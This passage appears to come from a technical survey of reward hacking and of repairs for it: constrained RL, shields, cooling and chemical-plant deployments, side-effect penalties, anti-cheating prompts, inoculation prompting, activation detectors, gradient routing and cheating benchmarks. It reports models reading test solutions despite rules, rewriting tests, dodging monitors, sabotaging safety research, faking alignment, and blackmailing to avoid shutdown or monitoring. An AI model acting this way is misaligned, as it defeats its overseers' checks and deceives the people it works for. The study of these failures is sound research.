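Çağatan and Zhao tested several ordinary changes to training that might avoid all this. They trained four Qwen2.5 models, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, on their text versions of the gridworlds. In the boat race, the two largest models learned to step back and forth over one arrow, earning about 22 points of visible reward (R) while R* ended near zero. In the grid with the absent supervisor, the largest model reached about 40 on R and 25 on R*.

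The problem persisted with larger models, with an algorithm that gave credit for individual steps, and with a memory of ten past steps instead of two. A prompt that urged the model to explore delayed the shortcut past the absent supervisor but didn't prevent it. A small bonus for varied output changed nothing in the grids with exploits, and a bonus ten times larger made the models incoherent.

Most of these changes help an agent search, but only some exploits come from poor search. In the boat race, proper laps like those of Qwen3-235B-Thinking earn slightly more visible reward than looping. The trained models never tried a full lap, so training had nothing better to reinforce. In the other grid, the shortcut earns more visible reward when the supervisor is away, so an agent that searched better would only find it sooner.

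All of these runs used a KL penalty with the same coefficient, 0.01. A stronger penalty would probably not have helped, because it would have kept the models closer to where they started. Before training, all four averaged −50 or lower on R* in the supervisor grid, mainly because they could hardly play it, and training raised R* as well as R.

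## Constraining actions and side effects

The repairs in the last two sections change the reward or limit how far training pursues it. A designer can also leave the reward and the environment unchanged and decide which of the agent's commands take effect. Designers can often do this even when other people control the environment. For example, an engineer installing a boiler's controller can't change the boiler's physics but can limit which valve settings the controller may request.

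### Limits on average and limits at every step

The standard version of the problem adds a cost C, which counts whatever the designer wants to limit, such as collisions during a shift. The agent has to

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where the averages are over many shifts and d is the allowance. A common way to solve this is to subtract λC from the reward and keep raising λ until the average cost falls to d. In the warehouse where rescanning earns 48 points a shift and honest work 10, let C be 1 for any shift with rescanning and 0 otherwise. Rescanning then stops paying once λ passes 38. The designer doesn't need to know that number in advance, as they would if they wrote the penalty by hand.

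But an optimiser will use the whole allowance. If d is 0.1, the best policy rescans all day in one shift out of ten and averages 0.1 × 48 + 0.9 × 10 = 13.8 points. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) points out that a limit on the average over starting positions can also leave some of them unsafe. A robot that starts from ten bays equally often could hit a shelf every time it leaves one of them, never hit anything from the other nine, and still meet a limit of 0.1 collisions per shift.

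An average is good enough for wear on the motors. To protect people, the designer will want a limit that holds at every step:

C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ≤ w for every t

Here C is the cost of a single step and w is the limit on that cost. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes methods that meet such a limit only after training has converged from methods that also meet it during training. Meeting it during training is harder because an agent that learns by trial and error normally has to exceed the limit before it can learn not to, so someone has to supply knowledge of the environment instead.

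### Shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a separate program, called a shield, that checks an agent's actions against a model of the environment before they take effect. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose freely and replace any unsafe choice.

In one example, an agent learns when to open the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank so that the heater uses as little energy as possible. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second can flow out at any time. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry.

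In the worst case, opening the valve adds 6 litres, because 2 litres a second flow in for three seconds and nothing flows out. Counting in whole litres, a tank at 93 would reach 99, but a tank at 94 would reach 100 and break the limit. The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres. After the valve closes, the tank can lose 3 litres before the valve may open again, so when the level gets low the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. Between those levels, the shield mostly does not restrict the agent. The shield needs no information about how energy use depends on the water level, which is what the agent has to learn.

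Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way prevents every violation, provided that the model covers everything the environment can do. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if the model allows that action to lead to a violation. But if a faulty pump delivers 3 litres a second, which the model does not cover, opening the valve at 93 litres can add as much as 9 litres, and the tank can overflow. Once the environment has departed from the model, their shield permits every action, so a real tank would need some other protection.

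A designer also needs a way to obtain the model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates it automatically from the code of a simulated grid world, but anyone who has that code can probably edit the environment too. To model a real tank, an engineer has to find out the largest possible flows.

The shield must also stay in place after training. If it replaces an unsafe choice and the agent receives the reward for the replacement, training doesn't discourage the unsafe choice. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that even punishing such choices doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids them. An agent moved to a system without the shield may therefore open the valve at 95 litres. A shield also doesn't correct the reward, so the agent can exploit a faulty energy meter while keeping the water level within limits.

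### Cooling systems and a chemical plant

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that by 2018 was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors and predicts how possible settings would affect energy use and temperature. It drops any setting whose effects it can't predict with confidence and, from the rest, picks the one that should use the least energy within the operators' safety limits. A local control system checks the chosen settings against its own limits before applying them. If the AI system breaks a limit or an operator switches it off, control passes smoothly back to the rules that ran the cooling before.

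Over nine months, the improvement in energy efficiency over past performance grew from 12% to around 30%. Gamble and Gao call the system safe and dependable, but they don't report how often it broke limits or returned to the old rules.

In a later project, described in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) used a similar algorithm to control the chillers, pumps and cooling towers at a university and in a building with shops and flats. The reward was the negative of the energy used. An agent could exploit this reward by switching the cooling off, so the constraints had to express everything else that the owners wanted.

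The team wrote 59 constraints on settings and 24 on sensor readings. The agent could guarantee the limits on settings, because it chose the settings itself. It could only predict the sensor readings, using ten neural networks, and it rejected an action if

average prediction + standard deviation of the predictions > limit

With a limit of 45°F, for example, an average prediction of 44.5°F passes if the standard deviation is 0.3 degrees and fails if it is 0.7. The more the networks' predictions vary, the further below the limit their average must be.

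The AI system and the existing rule-based controller ran each site on alternate days for three months. The AI system saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other. It kept sensor readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these were two field experiments, not a lasting, wide rollout.

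The building managers found it hard to list the constraints because, although they could easily recognise a bad situation, they had never had to write down every one in advance. Some of their limits contradicted each other and left the agent with no permitted action, so it handed control back to the old rules. Others forbade sensible settings that the old controller was using.

The limits also applied to sensor readings, not to the water's actual temperature. In one case, the main sensor had a limit of 45°F, and a sensor inside a chiller read 2 degrees higher. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it was if the main sensor was right. If the main sensor was reading too low, the agent would have made the water too warm without breaking any constraint.

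More recent industrial evidence is also encouraging. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) controlled the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The operator let them control 4 units per room at first, then 6, then all 10 or 11. Over more than 2,000 hours, they improved the cooling system's energy efficiency by 14 to 21% and observed no violations. However, if violations happened at random about once every 28 days, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time.

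Zhan and colleagues put the temperature limit into the reward instead of using a shield. The penalty is close to zero well below the limit and grows by about one unit per degree above it. So a penalty can be enough when the harm is overheating and the operator hands over control gradually. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, describes another system in which correcting the agent's actions reduced overheating far more than adjusting the reward did. It also reports that evidence from real deployments lags behind algorithm development.

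The longest record comes from a Japanese chemical plant owned by ENEOS Materials, where an AI system has operated a distillation tower for more than four years without problems caused by the model, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). Operators used to adjust two of the tower's valves about every 15 minutes. The engineers trained the system in a simulator, then had operators review its recommendations for six months before it took control. The system works within fixed limits, the plant's older alarms and interlocks stay on, and operators can stop it at any time. The plant cut its steam use by about 40% compared with manual control. The plant's technology supplier, Yokogawa, sponsored this coverage, and the figures come from a manager at ENEOS.

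These cases are well suited to constraints. The ENEOS system took over adjusting two valves, and Luo and colleagues' agent chose 12 settings, such as a chiller temperature between 40 and 52°F. Sensors measure most of what can go wrong, and problems usually develop slowly enough to catch by checking every few minutes. If the agent fails, an older controller or a human operator can take over.

A coding agent has none of these advantages to the same degree. Its actions are lines of text, so nobody can list them in advance. No sensor measures whether a command will harm another company. Somebody can stop the agent, but usually no older system can finish its work.

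### Penalising side effects nobody listed

An agent can do harm that its designers never thought of limiting. One response is to penalise large effects in general. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) proposes measuring an effect by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer picks n auxiliary goals, which can be random, and trains the agent on

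R(s, a) − (λ/n)·Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The weight λ sets how large the penalty is for a given change. The penalty is a repair to the objective, although its purpose is to restrain actions.

Suppose the warehouse robot can save time worth 2 points by pushing a crate out of its way. There is one auxiliary goal, worth 8 if the robot does nothing, and λ is 0.5. Wedging the crate in a corner lowers that value to 2, so the penalty is 3, which is more than the push gains. Leaving the crate where the robot can easily move it back lowers the value only to 7.5, for a penalty of 0.25. The robot therefore avoids the push it can't undo, without needing a specific rule about crates. The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so it would also penalise an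 agent for acquiring a useful password.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a grid game with cells that live, die and spread by simple rules. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced the game as a benchmark for side effects, which it called a large and unsolved problem. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. The reward does not depend on the fragile green cells nearby, and the side-effect score measures how far the agent disturbs them. The table compares agents trained by the same algorithm with and without the penalty.

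| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

These are good results for a method that had no information about green cells. It needed only one auxiliary goal, generated from images the agent collected while moving at random. Turner and colleagues could not fully explain why one goal worked so well, or why using four or eight did not help further. They tested the agents in their training environments, so the table doesn't show how well the caution carries over to new ones.

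The penalty depends on what the designer compares the action with. Turner and colleagues also tried penalising any difference from the starting state. This protected more green cells than their method in two tasks, but the agents earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the world kept moving away from its starting state whatever the agent did, and the agent usually earned nothing.

Comparing each action with doing nothing avoids that problem but creates another. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) notes that an agent receives no penalty for a side effect that doing nothing would also have caused. If a self-driving car would crash when nobody steers it, the agent receives no penalty for crashing it. A car that follows the road would be a better baseline, but a designer would have to work out an equivalent baseline for every task.

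The weight, λ, matters just as much. Turner and colleagues raised it gradually to 0.1 during training. A final value of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. They tuned their settings on one task, where they could measure the damage to green cells, and reused them on the other three. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts the weight while the agent is running. It guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes, but somebody still has to recognise those outcomes.

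A side-effect penalty would do little to prevent many of the exploits in earlier sections. A robot that scans the same parcel all day can stop and do something else at any time, so its ability to pursue other goals barely changes. The 2019 paper describes a different benefit. It treats writing a reward as a repeated process in which the designer sees what went wrong and tries again. If the agent has broken nothing important, the designer can still try again.

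### Broad limits on access

Most constraints cover only harms that someone could name and measure. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checked whether they did anything the user had not authorised, such as changing the wrong item or writing to the wrong person. They did so in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% for ambiguous requests and averaged 8.4% for the rest. The benchmark could detect these errors because its designers had written down what each task authorised. A general rule allowing the agent to send email would not stop it from writing to the wrong person.

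Some limits don't need a list of harms. An agent with no network connection can't attack another company's server, whatever exploit it tries. The same reasoning applies to the network rules that companies use in training. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes two such limits for language-model agents, Progent, which grants each tool call only the access it needs, and POLAR, which blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse. Unlike a better grader, limits like these might have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, but only if they had also covered OpenAI's package server.

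Such limits can also block a lot of useful work. A coding agent without network access can't install the packages it needs. Removing internet access from UK AISI's cybersecurity tests makes them safer but less realistic. Gamble and Gao kept Google's cooling system within a narrow range of settings and accepted smaller energy savings, though they planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

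The purpose of a task is often an irreversible action, such as sending an email or paying a bill. The designer can ask a person to approve each action, but if an assistant sends 100 messages a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, the checking takes 50 minutes a day. Sometimes it takes less work to make the action reversible, for example by holding messages for ten minutes before sending them or moving deleted files to a folder from which the user can restore them.

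Even strict limits leave some exploits open. A coding agent can write the expected test answers into its program without a network connection, and anyone can delete those lines later. Restricting access would stop this only if the designer removed the agent's permission to edit the program, which it also needs for legitimate work.

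## Instructing and training models not to exploit loopholes

Unlike Sims's swimming creatures, a language model can take instructions, and it can often infer what a task is for without them. Designers can therefore try to correct a model's general tendency to exploit loopholes instead of closing each loophole separately. If this works, the repair also covers loopholes that nobody has found yet, and it still applies when the model runs on a customer's computer. For example, a coding agent could keep its permission to edit a program without writing the test answers into it.

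### Telling a model not to cheat

The easiest repair of this kind is to add a few sentences to the prompt. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode tested this on 22 models from seven companies. They used 23 tasks from Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles in which an agent has to find a hidden flag. The agents could search the web, where people have published solutions to such puzzles.

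Each model tried every task once under each of three prompts. One had no rule about cheating. The standard prompt told the model to find and use the real weakness, and not to look for the solution online or read the flag from files around the task. The severe prompt also said the test was monitored, listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

This produced 1,518 records. A language model read each one, a program searched them for suspicious commands, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. The team left out 23 records because under the standard prompt Grok 4.20 mostly stopped without trying.

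| | No rule | Standard prompt | Severe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that involved cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 of 210 | 30 of 204 | 11 of 185 |
| Tasks solved honestly | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Attempts that used the web to cheat | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Attempts that searched the test's own files | 15 | 29 | 20 |

The prompts reduced cheating without making the models worse at the puzzles. From the first column to the last, passes with cheating fell by 67 and honest passes rose by 42, so the models could apparently solve many of the puzzles without cheating.

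But the first column may overstate the models' tendency to exploit loopholes. Looking up a published solution defeats the purpose of the test, so it counts as an exploit, but a model with a search tool and no rule against using it might reasonably think searching is allowed. Some of the improvement probably came from adding that rule. The 8.5% is more worrying, because those models had read a list of forbidden actions. In seven cases, a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

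Some of the remaining cheating also seems to have shifted to a different form. Seven models that had not searched the test's files under the first prompt did so under the severe one, although with one attempt per task, some of this could be chance.

Chance matters even more for the claim that prompts can backfire. In a blog version of the study, Kouremetis (2026) wrote that the severe prompt increased cheating in four models. The full paper treats the increases it found as noise, since two runs of the same model can differ by about 4 tasks out of 23. The largest increase was in Gemini 3 Flash, which cheated on 7 tasks with no rule, 16 under the standard prompt and none under the severe one. Its sessions under the standard prompt were unusually long, and the increase was not significant once the team corrected for the number of comparisons. The study gives little reason to think these prompts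 backfire, but it does show that models respond to them very differently. Under the severe prompt, cheating fell from 15 tasks to none in Claude Opus 4.8 but only from 12 to 10 in Grok 4.20.

UK AISI found similar rates in its own cybersecurity tests, which have clear rules. According to The Decoder, the five models cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs. Kouremetis and colleagues note that when UK AISI asked about the cheating, the models acknowledged less than half the time that it was against the rules. They may have misunderstood the rules or been unwilling to admit breaking them.

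### Warnings that don't name the loophole

Dreadnode's severe prompt listed exploits the team already knew about. A designer who knows about a loophole can often close it, so a prompt is most useful when it stops exploits it doesn't mention. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested this by planting a loophole in each of 89 command-line tasks. The loophole was a folder containing the reference solution and the tests, and software recorded any attempt to open those files.

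They then ran five models with prompts that revealed more and more about the loophole. The table shows the percentage of runs in which a model opened the files.

| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | "There may be an information leak" | "Don't open solutions or tests" | "Don't read this folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
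| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

(The column headings paraphrase the prompts.)

Roth and colleagues consider the second column of figures the most realistic, since designers can't describe a loophole they don't know about. This general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Even a hint about the kind of loophole lowered it much more. Gemini's rate rose after the general warning, which could be chance with fewer than 90 runs per prompt, but it showed no sign of the large fall seen in the others.

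Some of the models' reasoning suggests why general warnings fail. In one run, Gemini considered whether using the reference solution was an exploit and decided that it was valid problem-solving. Opus 5 was warned about a leak but still opened the reference solution to learn its method, arguing that this was different from reading the answer. Even under the most specific prompt, GLM-5.2 ran the files in the forbidden folder, reasoning that the rule only forbade reading them.

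The recorder is more dependable than a judge, but it misses every exploit except the planted one, and it counts agents that open a file without using what they find. It also doesn't distinguish open copying from secret copying, which is much worse for the user. In one run without a warning, Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them.

Exploiting loopholes may also not be a single habit that can be repaired. Roth and colleagues gave four of the models another set of coding tasks, whose tests contradicted the written instructions. All four exploited at least 78% of these tasks. GLM-5.2 exploited the fewest, although it had opened the planted files most often of the four. A prompt or training method that works against one kind of exploit therefore needs separate tests against others.

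### How a learned exploit spreads

What a model learned in training can also counteract its instructions. Anthropic's experiment with 80 exploitable environments showed that the effects of such training can extend well beyond tests.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained models in coding environments with loopholes. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models learned to exploit the environments, then sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and only pretended to go along with their training. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when one narrow bad habit spreads to other behavior like this. It presumably happens because the text that models first learn from links cheating with other bad conduct, so rewarding cheating strengthens all of it.

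MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which the prompt tells the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still earns reward for doing so, but it is following its instructions, so training is less likely to make it dishonest in general. Developers remove the prompt after training. Of the remedies the team tried, inoculation prompting most reliably prevented the exploits from leading to general dishonesty, although the models still learned to exploit the environments.

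Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly released model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, along with hints about possible exploits, such as ending the program before the tests ran. In the runs where the model learned to use exploits, it used them almost 100% of the time by the end of training.

The researchers then averaged ten measures of misconduct. One scenario let the model frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, and another let it use blackmail to block a new monitoring system. Five runs without protection scored between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. Runs with inoculation prompts and models trained in a repaired version of the environment both scored about the same as models that had never learned to exploit.

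This repair is unusual because it leaves the exploit in place and limits the damage from learning it. It could be useful when designers suspect that an environment has loopholes they haven't found. But it can also make models learn exploits faster, and the evidence is mixed. Jose and Stastny note that a replication by UK AISI researchers found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

### Documents that changed what the model said

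Inoculation prompting works only if the developer controls the prompts used in training. Jose and Stastny studied whether a model could carry the protection into later training that they didn't control. They generated about 56,000 documents, around 200 million tokens (pieces of words), that presented exploits as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. They trained Llama on these documents, mixed with ordinary text, before reinforcement learning.

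This seemed to work at first, as the model described exploiting favourably, defended that view in debates and rated examples of its own exploits more highly. But after the same reinforcement learning as before, the four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, all worse than any unprotected run. If the documents had made no difference, the chance of the four highest of the nine scores all falling in the document group would have been 1 in 126, or about 0.8%.

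The documents had already caused some misconduct in the blackmail scenario before reinforcement learning began. This early misconduct doesn't account for the whole result, since the document-trained runs were still worse with that scenario excluded.

To test whether such documents could influence later training, Jose and Stastny wrote another 19,000 that linked exploiting loopholes with a different trait, a preference for judging actions by their consequences. After reinforcement learning, the model gave more answers that showed this preference. They conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and other bad conduct.

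The amount of training may also matter, since two hundred million tokens is very little compared with a model's original training. The study also used only one model and one environment. Even so, its results are a strong reason not to judge a repair by asking the model what it thinks of exploits, because the documents changed the model's answers to those questions and made its later misconduct worse.

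### Looking for shortcuts in a model's internal activity

Another approach, representation engineering, detects or changes a model's behaviour through its hidden states instead of relying on its output. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that a language model uses at each layer to represent the text it is processing. The method uses directions in the space of hidden states, such as the steering vectors in the first section.

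Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, looked for a direction that represents taking shortcuts. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with programming. In one pair, the first speaker plans to close customer complaints without fixing them, because the score counts closures, and the second plans to fix the problem. Let hᵢ⁺ be the hidden state for the shortcut sentence in pair i, and hᵢ⁻ the hidden state for the honest one. The direction is the average difference:

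d = (1/N)·Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

They used 60 pairs to calculate d. In the other 20, the shortcut sentence always scored higher along that direction.

During reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem. Wu and Tang calculate a shortcut score, h·d, for each attempt. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which that score exceeds the group's average. If z is positive, they multiply the attempt's reward by

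1 − α/(1 + e^(−z))

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Attempts with below-average scores keep their full reward. Suppose an exploit earns 3.5 points and has a z of 1. When α is 1, it keeps about 0.9 points. When α is 2, its reward becomes −1.6, so training pushes the model away from it. This change of sign may explain why doubling α cut exploitation from 84.0% to 24.9% in one model. It also means that an honest solution with an above-average shortcut score loses all its reward or more.

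Wu and Tang let two small models rewrite the function that tested the models' programs. At first the models wrote new tests that their own code couldn't pass. They then tried to solve the problems honestly, but the problems were hard and they earned little reward. After about 25 steps they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with a line that only printed a message. On easier problems, one of the two models never went back to exploiting. Giving a model tasks it can solve may therefore prevent some exploits without a new detector.

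The table compares results on programming problems the models hadn't seen in training. Exploit rates come from tests in which the models could rewrite the test function, and honest solve rates from tests in which they couldn't. All figures are percentages.

| Training method | Phi-4-mini exploits | Phi-4-mini honest solutions | Llama-3.2-3B exploits | Llama-3.2-3B honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
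| No protection | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Shortcut direction suppressed as the model writes | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Penalty from an AI judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Reward reduced by shortcut score | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| No access to the test function in training | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

Reducing the reward worked better than the other objective repairs and produced similar improvements in two Qwen3 models that had already been through reinforcement learning. But the environment repair in the last row did far better than any objective repair. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access is usually simpler, but they gave the models access in order to study exploitation under controlled conditions.

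It is also unclear how long the shortcut score would remain a good detector. A model trained to lower its score might learn exploits that the score doesn't detect. Wu and Tang found that the direction barely changed during reinforcement learning, but they tested only models trained without the penalty, so the training did not favor exploits that evade the score.

### Putting exploits in a part of the model that developers can remove

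Penalising the exploits a monitor detects can teach a model to use ones it misses. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic puzzle from the Countdown-Code testbed. The model must reach a target number using each of several given numbers once, and it writes both its solution and the function that tests it. Their monitor caught only one exploit, which was replacing the test with one that always passed. When they penalised what the monitor caught, the model stopped using that exploit. Instead, in about 26% of attempts, it removed the rule that each number may be used only once, so a developer relying on the monitor would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

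Their alternative uses the monitor to decide which part of the model learns from an attempt, and doesn't change the attempt's reward:

1. Add two sets of new neurons to the model, one to keep and one to delete later. Leave the original model unchanged.
2. Let the model attempt the tasks with both sets switched on.
3. When the monitor flags an attempt, update only the set that will be deleted, at double strength. Update both sets on all other attempts.
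4. Alongside this, train the model with only the first set switched on, preferably on similar tasks without loopholes.
5. Delete the second set before deployment.

The earlier example of 16 attempts, with 4 copied fixes, 2 honest successes and 10 failures, shows how this method differs from a penalty. If the monitor flags all four copies, the method leaves them out of the average reward, which is then 2/12, or about 0.17. Copies and honest successes are both about 0.83 above the average, but the copies change only the neurons that the developer will delete. An exploit that the monitor missed would get no more reward than one it caught, so training gives the model no reason to hide exploits.

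In the arithmetic puzzle, the complete model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts. After the team deleted the second set of neurons, exploits of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than before training. This improvement depended on the routing, because when both sets learned from every attempt, the model still used exploits about 22% of the time after the deletion. Inoculation prompting also reduced exploits but did not eliminate them.

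The team found the same pattern in six toy environments with a very small model. In one, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is and earned a small bonus for using words like "actually" and "indeed". The monitor caught every such word except "indeed", so when the caught words were penalised, the model learned to say "indeed" every time. Routing largely stopped the model from using these words, including "indeed".

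In a larger test, the team trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded work on coding tasks. Half of the recordings contained exploits, and the team labelled a fifth of those. When prompted to exploit 99 new tasks, the routed model exploited none, while the untrained model exploited about 30%. Without that prompt, the routed model's advantage was much less clear, because most of the methods exploited fewer than about 5% of the tasks. The team trained only one model per method.

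The method can fail if the complete model only exploits, because it then produces no honest attempts to learn from. Some honest skills can also end up in the neurons that the developer deletes. Without the extra training in step 4, honest performance fell almost to zero in two of the toy environments. The method also depends on exploits having something in common. If the second set learns only the exploits that the monitor catches, the others may remain after the deletion.

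These results are promising, especially because the method reduced exploits that the monitor couldn't detect. But Ward and colleagues chose environments where penalties were known to fail and used simple monitors with deliberate blind spots. Their reinforcement learning tasks also involved a single answer, which is very different from an agent working for hours.

### Training on written principles

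Developers have also written general descriptions of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. A good set of principles could cover situations that developers did not anticipate when they wrote prompts, built monitors or listed exploits.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five values behind the new version: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and it requires a model to understand what people want instead of simply carrying out the literal instruction. A model that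 fully followed it would therefore rarely exploit a loophole it recognised.

That is what OpenAI wants, but according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), the company says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised document and that it is exploring new training methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version much like the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Difficult cases matter for loopholes because a model can easily state that it should respect a user's intent and still generate a justification for a particular shortcut.

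Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026 and uses it to train Claude. Jose and Stastny point out that the constitution explicitly includes inoculation prompting, so at least one of its ideas has experimental support. Anthropic also says it realised after Claude 4 that its safety training needed to improve, because models had sometimes done things like blackmailing engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down.

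The evidence on whether general principles change behaviour is mixed. Jose and Stastny cite an experiment in which a model was trained on documents that linked certain tastes in cheese with pro-American values, and later training in one of these traits also produced the other. They also cite OpenAI research in which training on documents about good AI behaviour improved scores on tests similar to the documents, but the improvement often disappeared after further training or in more realistic tests.

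Newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5 in UK AISI's simulated challenges, but Anthropic changed more than one part of its training between models, so the constitution may not be the reason. A fair test would be to train two otherwise identical models, only one of them on the principles, and give both loopholes that neither had encountered before. Jose and Stastny's negative result is also inconclusive, because they think companies probably train on such principles at a much larger scale than they did.

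## Testing whether a repaired model stays repaired

Developers seldom publish experiments that isolate one change to a model's training, so most of the evidence on whether their repairs worked comes from tests of finished models. Those tests reflect the combined effect of everything the developer did. The newest results are very good, at least for models from two companies.

### Cheating rates near one per cent

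The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, calculated the share of runs in which the agent cheated in each scenario, and averaged the 25 shares. It keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a store of build files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report,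 and a grader that checked only free space would have rewarded it.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Four models that anyone can download | Various | 16.6 to 44.1 |
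| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5 on the same scenarios, which is probably too large a difference to be chance. Something Anthropic changed between the two seems to have reduced cheating.

Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. It pays for the public tests itself and, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), keeps editorial control of the results.

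How precise is the 0.8%? Five runs of 25 scenarios would make 125 runs, and one cheating run among them would give exactly 0.8%. The actual total is probably larger, because 1.1% and 4.1% can't come from 125 runs that all count equally. But extra runs add less information than their number suggests, since an agent that cheats once in a scenario will often do so again. Gray Swan's 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which implies a standard error of about 1.68 percentage points. The number of independent runs that would give an interval this wide is roughly

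0.041 × 0.959 / 0.0168² ≈ 140

So 125 independent runs reasonably approximate the real design. One cheating run in 125 gives an exact 95% interval of 0.02% to 4.4% for the cheating rate. GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore cheat about as often as Fable 5.2, but it can't plausibly cheat nearly as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash.

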